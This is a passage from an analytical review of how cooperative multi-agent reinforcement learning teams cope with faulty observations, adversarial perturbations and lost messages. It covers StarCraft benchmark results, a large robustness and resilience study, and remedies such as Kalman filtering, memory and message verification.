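The players would do better without the confirmations. If the computers could send only one message, the second player would take the risk whenever the message arrived, so the first player would expect to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 by taking it too. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, shows that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when the messages are timed more realistically and can extend to more than two players.

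A team with a shared reward can do better than Rubinstein's players, who each care only about their own payoff. Suppose the team loses 2 whenever one agent takes the risk alone, whichever agent it is. The team can adopt the rule that the first agent takes the risk in the rare situation and the second takes it after receiving one message, ignoring any later ones. The team's average reward in the rare situation is then 0.97, and neither agent could raise the team's reward by changing only its own behaviour.

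But always playing safe is also stable, because an agent whose teammate always plays safe can only lose by taking a risk. A team that learns by trial and error can therefore settle on playing safe, even though a much better pair of policies exists. Centralised training may make the better pair easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that the team will find it.

### Teammates in unfamiliar situations

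One agent's mistake can also harm teammates whose own information is perfect. They learned to respond to a partner that behaved sensibly and may respond badly to one that doesn't.

Agents encounter some of their teammates' mistakes in training because many algorithms make agents try random actions, but these mistakes are usually brief. If each action is random 5% of the time late in training, the chance that an agent's next ten actions are all random is about one in ten trillion. A biased sensor can easily cause an agent to make ten mistakes in a row, and the agent's teammates will have had almost no practice with a partner like that.

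*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) notes a related weakness in QMIX. The network that estimates the team's total reward is trained assuming that every agent picks its best action, so its estimates are poor when one agent doesn't. The agents don't use that network after training, but their own networks learned from the same games.

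In an early test of how much one agent matters, Lin and colleagues trained five StarCraft soldiers with QMIX to fight an opposing force of the same size and composition. They then disturbed only one soldier's observations, in a way designed to do as much harm as possible. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The misled soldier typically left its team at the start of the battle and hid until the others were almost beaten.

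Most of this collapse didn't depend on a clever choice of errors, since the team won only 3.4% of its games when Lin and colleagues made the same soldier act at random. The two sides were nominally equal in strength, so losing the use of one soldier in five may be enough to lose nearly every battle, even if the other four fight as well as before. A control with only four soldiers would have shown how much of the loss came from the missing soldier and how much from teammates responding badly.

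The win rate also exaggerates the damage because a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one. With random actions, the average reward fell by less than half, to 11.1. The experiment is good evidence that one agent's wrong information can make a team lose, but much weaker evidence that the agent's teammates became confused.

### Independent noise with correlated effects

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. This assumption can fail even if their sensor noise is independent. *SIGMA* (Li, 2027), released in August 2026, tested this in two StarCraft battles, one with five soldiers against six and the other with eight against nine.

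At each step, Li computed the agents' action scores twice from the same state, history and available actions, once with clean observations and once with independent Gaussian noise added to each agent's observation. The relative difference between an agent's two sets of scores measures how strongly the noise affected that agent at that step. Li then grouped agents with similar observations and calculated how closely the effects on different agents rose and fell together.

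In the smaller battle, the average correlation was 0.308 between agents in the same group and 0.076 between agents in different groups. In the larger battle, the averages were 0.346 and 0.265. When Li randomly assigned the agents to groups of the same sizes, the difference almost disappeared in both battles. Noise also affected some groups much more than others.

It is less clear that cooperation causes the correlation. Agents with similar observations may simply be in similar danger, and a soldier surrounded by enemies probably has more sensitive action scores than one standing at the back. Part of the correlation may also come from the design of SIGMA, the paper's proposed method. SIGMA averages information within each group and passes the result to every member, so one agent's noise directly affects its teammates' decisions.

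This correlation also differs from the two robots' identical errors, which were in the same direction and so kept their actions from clashing. Li measured the size of the effects but not their direction. Two soldiers may both be badly misled at the same moment and still choose actions that don't fit together, which could leave a whole part of the line in disarray.

The paper also compares win rates for QMIX, SIGMA and HYGMA, an earlier method that shares information within groups. The noise level is the standard deviation of the error added to each observation:

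| Battle | Method | No noise | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | QMIX | 79.9% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 11.9% |
| 5 against 6 | HYGMA | 96.9% | 88.8% | 83.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 against 6 | SIGMA | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 against 9 | QMIX | 83.1% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 16.3% |
| 8 against 9 | HYGMA | 98.5% | 88.1% | 77.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 against 9 | SIGMA | 97.2% | 95.0% | 91.9% | 94.4% |

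Some of these results don't fall steadily as the noise increases. QMIX improved from 35.6% to 40.0% in the smaller battle, and SIGMA from 91.9% to 94.4% in the larger one. The extra noise probably didn't cause these gains. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance. Larger sets of tests are a better guide to typical losses.

SIGMA's 94.4% at the strongest noise is also surprising given the likely size of the inputs. In Lin and colleagues' version of the game, inputs ranged from −1 to 1. If Li used the same scale, errors with a standard deviation of 5 would hide almost everything in a single observation. Sharing information between agents may have helped. The game also gives each agent an exact list of its available actions, which shows which enemies are within range, so the agents may have had much better information than the noise level suggests.

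HYGMA's results suggest that close cooperation can be a liability. In the smaller battle, HYGMA beat QMIX by 17 percentage points without noise, but at the strongest noise level it won almost no games while QMIX still won 12%. That would fit Lin and colleagues' suspicion that the cooperation that makes a team strong also makes it more vulnerable to the failure of one member. In the larger battle, however, HYGMA stayed ahead of QMIX at every noise level.

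## How much performance do teams lose in tests with wrong information?

When researchers add errors to the observations of teams trained on exact information, performance barely drops in some tests, while in others the teams lose nearly every game. Carefully chosen errors do far more damage than random errors of the same size, and some tasks barely require the information that the test alters.

### From almost no loss to almost total loss

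In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained StarCraft teams with QMIX and MAPPO, then shifted the numbers in the agents' observations by 0.05, up or down, whichever made an agent less likely to pick its best action. In a battle between two teams of eleven soldiers, QMIX's win rate fell from 100% to 0% and MAPPO's from 100% to 31%. In a smaller battle, QMIX fell from 97% to 9% and MAPPO from 100% to 66%. Only QMIX fell below 15% in their results, although Guo and colleagues write that both algorithms did.

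Newer tests can show equally large losses. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tested four agents that had to find paths across a small grid without blocking each other. They succeeded 95.8% of the time with exact observations and 2.5% of the time under the most harmful errors. A small error often changed one agent's move, which blocked a neighbour and jammed the whole team.

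The traffic-light controllers in *HALight* (2026) lost very little performance with unreliable communication. They already had to work with 40% of their lane observations missing. They had trained with perfect communication, but average travel times stayed close to normal when up to half of the messages between junctions were lost, and rose only slightly when messages arrived up to five steps late. Perhaps the controllers get most of the information they need from their own lanes. A run with no messages would have shown how much the messages helped.

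How much performance a team loses also depends on the design of its policy. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), one agent lost its audio input in half of all steps. A system that keeps a running prediction of the state fell from a 91.4% success rate to 85.2%, while a simpler baseline had a success rate of only 30.9% with the same loss of audio.

### A larger study under common conditions

These tests differ in task, algorithm and type of error all at once, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues is much larger and applies the same kinds of error to many tasks. They trained teams on 18 tasks:

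- Six tasks use a pair of robot hands, for example to stack blocks or throw an object from one hand to the other.
- Six involve quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, which have to reach their goals without colliding.
- Three involve traffic. In one, the agents control the lights on a five-by-five grid of junctions, and in the other two they drive a line of cars behind a leader.
- Three involve grid voltage, with 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters as the agents.

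Li and colleagues call these "real-world environments" because they resemble real robots or draw on real data, but all the scores come from simulators.

For each of the 18 tasks, they trained teams with default hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of the network) and then changed one at a time. This gave 34 versions, each of which they trained five times with different random seeds. Every trained team received 27 scores: one with exact information, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. The study's 82,620 experiments are the product 5 × 18 × 34 × 27, which implies 3,060 trained teams. The formula has no separate factor for the three algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, and it is unclear how the 34 versions divide among them. The study took about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics cards, or 26 years on a single card.

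Six of the 13 kinds of disturbance affect observations, so fewer than half of the robustness scores involve wrong state information. The errors are Gaussian noise, errors that change the agent's behaviour as much as possible at each step, or errors that a trained adversary picks to do lasting harm. Each type has two versions, one that disturbs every agent with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and one that disturbs a single agent with a budget of 0.2. Six more disturbances affect the agents' actions in a similar pattern, and the last one changes the environment, for example by making obstacles larger.

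The two measures differ in when the disturbance happens. If u is a disturbance and s_u is the state in which it leaves the team, then

robustness = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | u continues throughout]

resilience = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s_u, no further disturbance]

with both averaged over the possible disturbances. In one test, two quadrotors with noisy observations reached the area around their goals but kept drifting off them. Once the noise stopped, they flew to their goals normally, so they were resilient but not robust. Another pair was robust but not resilient. These quadrotors reached their goal despite extra obstacles, but when they had to start again from a point close to the goal, one accelerated too hard and overshot. (The study's appendix swaps the labels of these two cases.)

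### When clean performance is a good guide

Teams that did well with exact information also tended to do well under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between scores with exact information and scores under disturbance separately for different groups of tests, then compared it with the average loss in each group. The weakening of the correlation closely followed the loss (r = 0.85, p < .001). For resilience, the figure was 0.76.

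When errors are tiny, a team's disturbed and clean scores must correlate because they are almost the same. The more useful finding is that this correlation no longer holds at the larger errors tested. A designer who expects only small errors can concentrate on clean performance, but one who expects large errors can't use it to choose between policies.

The pattern was much weaker for disturbed actions (r = 0.37, p = 0.19). It became significant (r = 0.69, p < .05) after Li and colleagues removed MADDPG, which coped unusually well when a single agent acted wrongly. Because they removed it after seeing the results, the second correlation is weaker evidence than a p-value below .05 would normally be.

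*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared MAPPO with a new method called LEICA while replacing some of the agents' actions with random ones. LEICA performed significantly better when 10% or 20% of the actions were random. At 40%, both performed badly and the difference was no longer significant.

### Does robustness to one kind of error carry over to another?

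Li and colleagues correlated the teams' scores under each kind of disturbance with their scores under every other kind. Correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances were significantly lower than correlations within each type (F(2, 153) = 9.53, p < .001 for robustness). They call the three types "uncorrelated", but the test only shows that correlations between types are lower, not that they are zero.

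They make the same claim about errors in one agent and errors in all agents (F(1, 142) = 4.36, p < .05), but the evidence for it is weak. The 142 implies that the test used 144 correlations, but twelve kinds of disturbance form only 66 different pairs. A full 12-by-12 table has 144 cells because it contains each pair twice, plus each kind's correlation with itself, which is always 1. The 153 in the other test implies 156 correlations, exactly twice the 78 pairs that 13 kinds can form. If the analysis did count every pair twice, counting each pair once would roughly halve both F values. The difference between observation, action and environment would still be significant, but the F value for one agent versus all agents would drop to about 2, below the roughly 4 needed for significance at the 5% level.

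The comparison also changes both the number of agents with errors and the size of those errors, which are twice as large when only one agent has them. In a two-agent task, the error budgets add up to 0.2 whether one or both agents have errors. In the largest voltage task, they add up to 3.8 when all 38 agents have errors and 0.2 when only one does.

M3DDPG, an earlier method that trains agents against small errors in everyone's actions, provides some direct evidence for the claim. Its teams can fail when one agent behaves very badly. In one StarCraft battle, a hostile soldier walked away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last teammate to face three opponents.

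Results for single agents are similar. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines tests on a simulated running robot. Observation noise caused large losses at both levels tested, while action noise caused smaller losses that grew faster from one level to the next. A policy's score at one level of one kind of noise is therefore a poor predictor of its scores at other levels or under other kinds of noise.

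Li and colleagues found that the three algorithms had similar robustness overall, but MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to wrong observations and MADDPG to wrong actions. They attribute MAPPO's and HAPPO's success to their centralised critics, but that can't be the whole explanation, since MADDPG has one too. They explain MADDPG's result more convincingly: it adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so its policies train with slightly wrong actions.

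### The disagreement over EIR-MAPPO

As further evidence that robustness doesn't carry over, Li and colleagues cite EIR-MAPPO, a method that trains teams to withstand wrong actions. They write that its policies remain vulnerable to wrong observations. However, *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method and has the same lead author, reports that EIR-MAPPO held up against wrong observations even though it had not been trained on them.

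EIR-MAPPO trains a team to cope with a traitor by letting an adversary control one agent in half of the training games. Each agent has an extra network that uses the agent's history to estimate which teammate might be the traitor, so the agent can work with the others and avoid being misled. To test the effect of observation errors, Li, Guo and colleagues disturbed one agent's observations with budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in a simple two-player game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle.

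The policies should pass this test because, if only one agent has wrong information, it can harm the team only through its own actions. The traitor in training could take any action, so a team that withstands the worst possible traitor also withstands a misled teammate. This holds as long as training found the worst traitor and whoever picks the false observations has no more information than the traitor had.

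The argument fails if every agent has wrong information, because no reliable teammates are left and the networks that should identify the traitor also receive false inputs. Li, Guo and colleagues didn't test this case, whereas half of the observation tests in the 2025 study disturb all agents. Their StarCraft battle also gave the team four soldiers against three, so it could lose one and still fight on equal terms.

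The 2025 study doesn't test EIR-MAPPO. Its correlations come from ordinary policies, and the only robust training method it examines is ERNIE. Its statement about EIR-MAPPO therefore rests on the 2023 paper, which doesn't support it. The 2023 paper did find the opposite failure in RMAAC, which He and colleagues designed for wrong observations and which withstood those but not wrong actions. The 2025 study may have mixed up the two. For a single misled agent, the 2023 result is the better evidence. Neither paper shows how EIR-MAPPO would perform if the whole team had wrong information.

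### How much tuning alone can achieve

Li and colleagues also looked for the best combination of hyperparameters for each task. On average, this raised clean performance by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. When they applied the same settings to teams trained with ERNIE, the gains were 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%.

The study measures the effect of a hyperparameter against what default training had achieved:

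gain = (new score − default score) / (default score − untrained score)

Tuning can raise a team's scores both with exact information and under disturbance, yet increase the share of performance it loses to errors. Suppose an untrained team scores 0, and a default team scores 100 with exact information and 60 under disturbance, a loss of 40%. A gain of 34.78% under disturbance raises the 60 to about 81. The average gain with exact information raises the 100 to about 153, so the tuned team loses 47% under disturbance.

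The reported gains are probably higher than future gains would be, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings using the same scores they reported, and some settings will have scored best partly by luck. A fairer estimate would choose the settings on one set of disturbances and measure the gain on another.

Early stopping was one of the most helpful settings. Here it means keeping the version of a policy that had the best combined score for clean performance, robustness and resilience at any point in training, so that version can't have a lower combined score than the final one. Early stopping raised robustness by 13.62% and clean performance by only 2.85%. But it requires testing the team under disturbances during training, so it is already a mild form of preparing for particular errors.

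A higher learning rate for the critic than for the policies also helped consistently (t(161) = 10.02, p < .001). Parameter sharing, the common practice of giving all agents the same network, reduced performance on average but helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs. Leaky ReLU, a slightly different function inside each artificial neuron, helped when it was the only change. But its weight was slightly negative in a regression on the combined settings, so the gains from individual changes don't simply add up.

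In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter had a larger effect than switching to another algorithm. If researchers carefully tune a new robust training method but leave the ordinary policy at its default settings, they may credit the method with an improvement that tuning alone would have produced.

### Which agents matter most

In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) looked for the agents whose errors harm a StarCraft team most. They trained a network to estimate the team's future reward for any combination of actions. At each step, a search algorithm used these estimates to find the one or two agents that could do the most damage and the actions that would cause it. The researchers then altered those agents' observations by at most 0.1 to push them towards the harmful actions.

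The table compares this with random noise and with harmful errors in randomly chosen agents. It gives QMIX's win rates with one agent disturbed, then with two:

| Team | No errors | Random noise | Harmful errors, random agents | Harmful errors, critical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | 97% | 100%, 90% | 90%, 42% | 84%, 29% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 97% | 100%, 94% | 65%, 13% | 52%, 10% |
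| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 90% | 94%, 94% | 65%, 13% | 32%, 0% |
| 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 90% | 90%, 90% | 61%, 6% | 35%, 6% |

Random noise of this size did almost no harm. Choosing the agent carefully seems to matter most in the two larger mixed teams, and it made little difference among the eight marines, who all do the same job. Each win rate comes from only 32 games, so gaps of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance.

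The comparison also overstates how much it matters which agent is disturbed. The search picks actions that harm the team, while the errors in randomly chosen agents only make those agents less likely to do what they would otherwise have done, so some of the extra damage may come from the choice of action. In every battle, disturbing a second agent at random did more harm than choosing the first one carefully.

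The losses with one disturbed agent are smaller than in an earlier test by Lin and colleagues, where a team lost every battle when one of its soldiers was misled. Lin and colleagues misled the same soldier throughout, whereas Zhou and Liu changed which soldier they misled from step to step, which may have given each soldier time to recover.

Lin and colleagues' test did not show whether the team lost because it was one soldier short or because the others responded badly. Guo and colleagues come closer to an answer. They note that ten trained marines beat eleven opponents almost every time. When they added an eleventh marine and trained it to make the team lose, the team won 6% of its games with QMIX and none with MAPPO. The added marine couldn't attack its own side, so it must have done most of its damage by misleading its teammates. The comparison is imperfect because a team trained with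 ten marines may have learned different tactics from one trained with eleven. The added marine was also trained to cause losses, unlike a robot with a faulty sensor.

Teams can also fail when their observations are correct. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for starting positions from which such teams make incompatible choices. It uses a large gap between the agents' estimates of future reward as a warning sign. If one agent's estimate is 100 and its teammate's is 20, at least one is badly wrong, because the agents share the same reward. In most of the paper's tests, searching for these gaps found more failures than random or genetic search. Tests that only compare scores with and without disturbed observations would miss such failures.

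### How large is an error of 0.1?

Most of these tests give the size of the errors in the units of the network's inputs, which designers often rescale to a range such as −1 to 1. On that scale, the physical size of a 0.1 error depends on the input. For a position on a field 100 metres wide, it is 5 metres, about three times the 95% GPS error in Minneapolis. For the angle of a joint that can turn all the way round, it is 18 degrees, far more than a working sensor should be off by. For a home voltage between 114 and 126 volts, it is 0.6 volts, half the error of a meter that reads 1% low. Using the same error limit for all inputs can therefore be too harsh for one sensor and too lenient for another.

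Some tests use very large errors. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to the positions of enemy soldiers in StarCraft. If positions are scaled so that a soldier's sight radius is 1, about half of the errors are larger than half that radius. A team that does badly in this test may still do well with a decent sensor.

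*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) scales the noise to how much each input normally varies. This makes the inputs easier to compare, but a real sensor's error doesn't shrink just because the quantity it measures hardly changes. The paper also points out that a team can look robust because it barely uses its observations. The two robots with a fixed assignment would lose no performance in any noise test, but they might still fail if someone moved the points or replaced one of the robots.

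The range of errors tested is also narrow. The study by Li and colleagues uses six observation disturbances, but none is specifically a constant bias, a delay or a missing reading, all of which occur in deployed systems. Its results are therefore little help in predicting how a team would perform if its position data arrived 0.2 seconds late.

*AgentComm-Bench* (2026) is more useful to engineers because they can compare its settings directly with measurements from a radio link. It delays messages by up to 500 milliseconds, drops up to 80% of them, and corrupts up to 40% of each agent's observations with errors such as false detections and wrong positions. At the longest delay, the reported position of a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 15 metres behind its true position. By default, the benchmark applies each problem separately, whereas the drones in Melbourne faced strong wind and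 failing radio links at the same time.

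## Can better sensors, filtering or communication solve the problem?

An engineer could agree that wrong information makes teams fail and still see no reason to change how policies learn, because the obvious fix is to correct bad readings before they reach the policy. If that works well enough, the fourth premise is false.

Filtering can remove some errors completely. In Ahmed's path-finding test, each observation is a grid of zeros and ones marking obstacles, other agents and the direction of the goal. The attack could change each number by at most 0.2, yet it cut the ordinary policy's success rate from 95.8% to 2.5%. Robust training raised the worst result to 77.5%. Rounding every input to the nearest whole number would bring the ordinary policy back to 95.8%, because the attack never lowers a 1 below 0.8 or raises a 0 above 0.2. Rounding wouldn't help with a sensor that reports a wall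 where there is none, since that turns a 0 into a 1.

### More sensors

In the example of two robots that have to cover two points, the robots clash 26.7% of the time when each has a typical error of σ = 1 metre. If each robot averages four independent readings, σ halves to 0.5 metres and the clash rate falls to 4.4%.

The readings have to be independent, though. If every pair of a robot's four readings has a correlation of 0.5, the clash rate only falls to 18%, and even an unlimited number of such readings would leave it at 14%.

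Averaging can make clashes more frequent when all of one robot's sensors have the same bias. Suppose they understate the one-metre gap by 1.2 metres, so that on average the robot gets the order wrong. The robots clash 55% of the time with one reading each and 65% with four. With perfect averaging they always clash, because there is no noise left to occasionally offset the bias. If the bias is only half a metre, less than the gap, four readings each cut the clash rate from 37% to 17%.

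A single broken sensor also distorts an average. If one of four sensors reads 8 metres too high, the average is 2 metres too high. The median is safer because, when one of three sensors is far off, the median is always one of the two good readings. But this only works if the sensors fail separately. The vibration that corrupted one drone's position and height data in Durham would probably have shaken a second identical sensor on the same frame.

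Averaging over time also introduces a delay. If a sensor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the average of the last four readings is 0.15 seconds old. An object moving at 10 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time, so the delay adds more error than the averaging removed.

### Filtering with a model of motion

A Kalman filter reduces this lag by predicting where the object should be now. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

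estimate = prediction + K · (reading − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the sensor's error, so a poor sensor gets a small weight K. The correction reduces the error variance from P to (1 − K)P. By the next reading, it has grown by Q, the variance of the motion the model didn't predict.

Suppose the gap between the two robots changes unpredictably by about 20 centimetres between readings, so the variance of that change, Q, is 0.04, and the variance of the sensor error, R, is 1. The weight the filter gives each new reading, K, then settles at 0.18, and the typical error settles at 0.43 metres. If each robot runs its own filter and the gap is 1 metre when they choose, they clash 1.9% of the time. One filtered sensor does better here than four unfiltered sensors.

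The Kalman filter is the optimal estimator for linear systems with zero-mean Gaussian noise, as *Learning to Distributedly Estimate under Partially Known Dynamics* (2026) notes. Satellite errors don't meet these conditions, because they are often biased and change slowly. If the errors in successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, the same filter has a typical error of 0.86 metres, and the clash rate is 21%. The filter's error estimate is still 0.43 metres, because it is calculated from the assumed P, Q and R, not from the readings. The filter removes none of a constant bias. A designer can have it estimate the bias too, but this requires another source of information without the same bias.

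Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, added a filter in front of team policies trained without delays, leaving the policies unchanged. When a late message arrives, the filter corrects its estimate for the moment the message describes, then predicts forward to the present. If nothing arrives, it keeps predicting. Its motion model is a small neural network trained on recordings of the team playing without delays.

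In two particle-world games, this filter did about as well as *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, which trains the policy together with a component that reconstructs the delayed observations. This directly supports the engineer's objection, although both systems correct the observations and only *Rainbow Delay Compensation* also retrains the policy. For a six-step delay, the filter takes about 0.007 seconds, while the two versions of the trained component take 0.02 and 0.004 seconds.

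Teams trained on delayed observations without reconstruction did much worse, winning almost no games in two of the StarCraft battles in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*. Giving the critic exact states during training did not fix this. For delays, correcting the information therefore seems to matter more than training the policy on inaccurate information.

The filter also has limits. Mednikov and Gal assume that each agent knows its own state exactly and that every message carries a correct timestamp. A Kalman filter with a simple motion model failed on a jointed arm and a two-legged walker, so these tasks required the learned model. Even the learned model had a sizeable prediction error in the particle-world games, which Mednikov and Gal attribute to the difficulty of predicting agents' intentions. They also tested noisy observations, but compared their method only with a version of it that lacked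 the Kalman correction. A comparison with a policy trained on the same noise would have been more useful.

### Policies with memory

A policy can do some of this filtering itself if it has a memory, usually a recurrent network that carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. The memory has to compress the full record of observations and actions because that record grows at every step. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) discusses one useful summary, the set of all states still consistent with the record.

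Suppose that an adversary can shift a robot's position reading by at most 2 metres along a corridor:

1. The robot reads 5 metres, so it must be between 3 and 7.
2. It drives exactly 1 metre forward, so it must now be between 4 and 8.
3. It reads 8.5 metres, which on its own would mean between 6.5 and 10.5.
4. Only positions between 6.5 and 8 fit both readings, so the range has shrunk from 4 metres to 1.5.

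*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) combines an estimate of this set with worst-case planning, in which the agent picks the action whose worst outcome over the set is best. In single-agent tests on a grid game with large perturbations, the average score was 46 with the estimate alone, −71 with worst-case planning alone and 176 with both.

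The result was very different in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Sun and Zheng used a denoiser, a network that restores distorted game pictures to normal. An ordinary policy behind the denoiser scored 18.8 under strong attack, close to the 19.3 of the combined method. Two earlier robustly trained policies scored −20 and −21 under the same attack. So an ordinary policy with a good filter can far outscore robustly trained policies, at least when the perturbations are larger than those policies can handle. Each score is an average over only ten games. The test of worst-case planning alone was also a little unfair, because it reused a policy trained for the combined method.

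Sun and Zheng suspect that perturbations in the grid game often change the meaning of the state, because most false positions are also possible positions. In Pong, altered pixels usually produce an image the game could never show, which gives the denoiser something to correct.

An adversary can exploit this difference. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) generate false images that look real and fit what the agent saw a moment earlier. In one example, they remove the pedestrians from a crossing. The images contain no noise for a denoiser to remove, and rewards fell by more than half in various environments despite the best available defences. The attack is difficult to carry out because the adversary needs the true state at every step and full knowledge of the policy. But robust training may not help either. *Pessimistic-Behavior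 / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) trains an agent for the worst case within a fixed limit on how much an observation can change, and these false images exceed that limit.

Using memory to correct inaccurate readings also requires a form of robust training, because the network has to train with errors. If the latest reading is always exact in training, nothing teaches the network to check it against earlier ones.

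*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-legged robot that learned to score goals using only its own sensors. Its Kalman-type filter could misjudge the state when the ball was out of sight, so the researchers added a learned memory that corrected itself only when the robot saw the ball. After 30 minutes of practice, the robot scored every time, while a policy without memory never did. The robot practised with its sensors' real errors, so no simulator had to imitate them. However, the experiment used only one robot, so its memory didn't have to agree with another robot's.

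### Agreeing on one estimate

Communication can make the robots' mistakes match, which better private sensors can't do. Suppose the two robots exchange their single readings and both act on the average. The average gives the wrong order 7.9% of the time, and the robots then swap points needlessly, but they never clash. Their average penalty falls from 0.272 to 0.016.

The two robots don't even need to average their readings. If both act on one robot's single reading, the penalty is 0.032, compared with 0.045 when each uses four private readings, so a radio helps more in this task than six extra sensors.

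This advantage depends on the messages arriving. Suppose that each message gets lost independently with probability L, and that a robot which receives nothing uses its own reading. If one message is lost, one robot acts on the average and the other on its own reading, and they clash half as often as they would without any messages. Adding up the cases gives

P(clash) = 2p(1 − p) · L

where p is the chance that a single reading gives the wrong order. At σ = 1 metre the clash rate is 2.7% if 10% of messages are lost, and 24% if 90% are lost.

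Pooling observations doesn't remove an error that all the agents share, and agents can also agree on a poor plan when their readings are right. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) describes two robots looking for fires. Each has just seen that its own cell is empty but hasn't told the other. Because each is still unsure about its teammate's cell, both conclude that they should swap places. Their plans are consistent, but if they had pooled all their observations, they would have checked a third cell instead.

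Shimron and Indelman consider that constantly sharing all data takes too many resources. In their method, each robot works out what its teammate might have seen and which joint action would be best in each case. If one joint action is likely enough to be the best, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it requests data. The method still assumes that shared data arrive instantly and without errors.

### When most messages get lost

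Radio links can be much less reliable underwater, underground or after a disaster. If each attempt to send a message succeeds only 10% of the time, a robot needs 44 attempts for a 99% chance of getting it through. At 5 milliseconds per attempt, that takes 0.22 seconds, during which no one else can use the channel.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, try to rebuild the lost messages instead. Their module, Herald, sits between the radio and an unchanged policy. It predicts each missing message from the history and from whatever else has arrived, along with a confidence score that determines how much weight the policy's communication network gives the prediction. The messages are small enough to fit into one packet each. The table gives win rates in StarCraft with 90% of messages lost, except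 in the first and last columns:

| Battle | All messages arrive | Herald | Team's own prediction model | Lost messages left out | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | 81.8% | 79.2% | 36.8% | 74.3% | 51.6% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 80.8% | 79.3% | 36.0% | 61.9% | 50.6% |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 93.0% | 91.6% | 51.6% | 81.4% | 70.9% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 39.3% | 30.1% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
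| Corridor, 6 agents | 57.9% | 52.5% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |

Herald keeps 92.1% of the original win rate on average. But bad guesses can be worse than no communication, as they were in four of the five battles when the team used the prediction model it had learned in training. Repeating each teammate's last message also failed with five marines against six, where the team won 0.5% of its games.

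Hu and colleagues also retrained the policies jointly with two rival prediction modules, and win rates fell to 1% or less. This is weak evidence against robust training, because they retrained for only 10,000 steps, while the original policies had trained for 100,000 to 500,000. Longer training might well have produced higher win rates.

### How messages spread a false reading

When agents pool their readings, each agent's errors affect every other agent's estimate. Suppose one robot's sensor understates the gap by 3 metres. If the robots don't communicate, the other robot still gets the order right 84% of the time. If they average their readings, both get it wrong 76% of the time. Pooling still helps the team in this task, reducing the average penalty from 0.86 to 0.15, because two robots that make the same mistake merely swap points. But if the robots were estimating the position of a cliff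 edge, pooling could cause both to drive over it.

A false reading can also gain weight as agents pass it on. Suppose robot A sends its reading to B and C, which each average it with their own and send the result to D. D then averages the two results with its own reading. A's reading now makes up a third of D's estimate, although it is only one of four readings. If A is wrong by 6 metres and the other readings are correct, D's estimate is wrong by 2 metres, instead of the 1.5 metres that an equal average of all four would give. B and C also look like two independent sources, although both used A's reading.

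Hu and colleagues point out that when an agent with memory accepts a manipulated message, the message distorts the agent's record of past communication, which in turn affects how it interprets later messages. Their method, Herald, therefore adds a verifier that predicts what a teammate's message should contain and compares the actual message with that prediction. The verifier accounts for how uncertain the prediction is, so a surprising message after a long silence isn't automatically suspicious. It then checks the message against those from other teammates, giving more weight to the ones that seem trustworthy. If a message fails, Herald treats it as lost and uses its own prediction instead.

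The verifier restored much of the lost performance, even when manipulated messages were more frequent than in its training. In one test, though, the team sometimes did better without it. The manipulated messages in that test had only 10 of their 33 entries changed, and a mostly accurate message is more useful than none when 90% of genuine messages are lost. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate verifier for each of three kinds of manipulation, and assumed that an agent's own data are always genuine. A faulty sensor on the agent itself would therefore go undetected, and could cause the verifier to flag teammates' genuine messages as manipulated.

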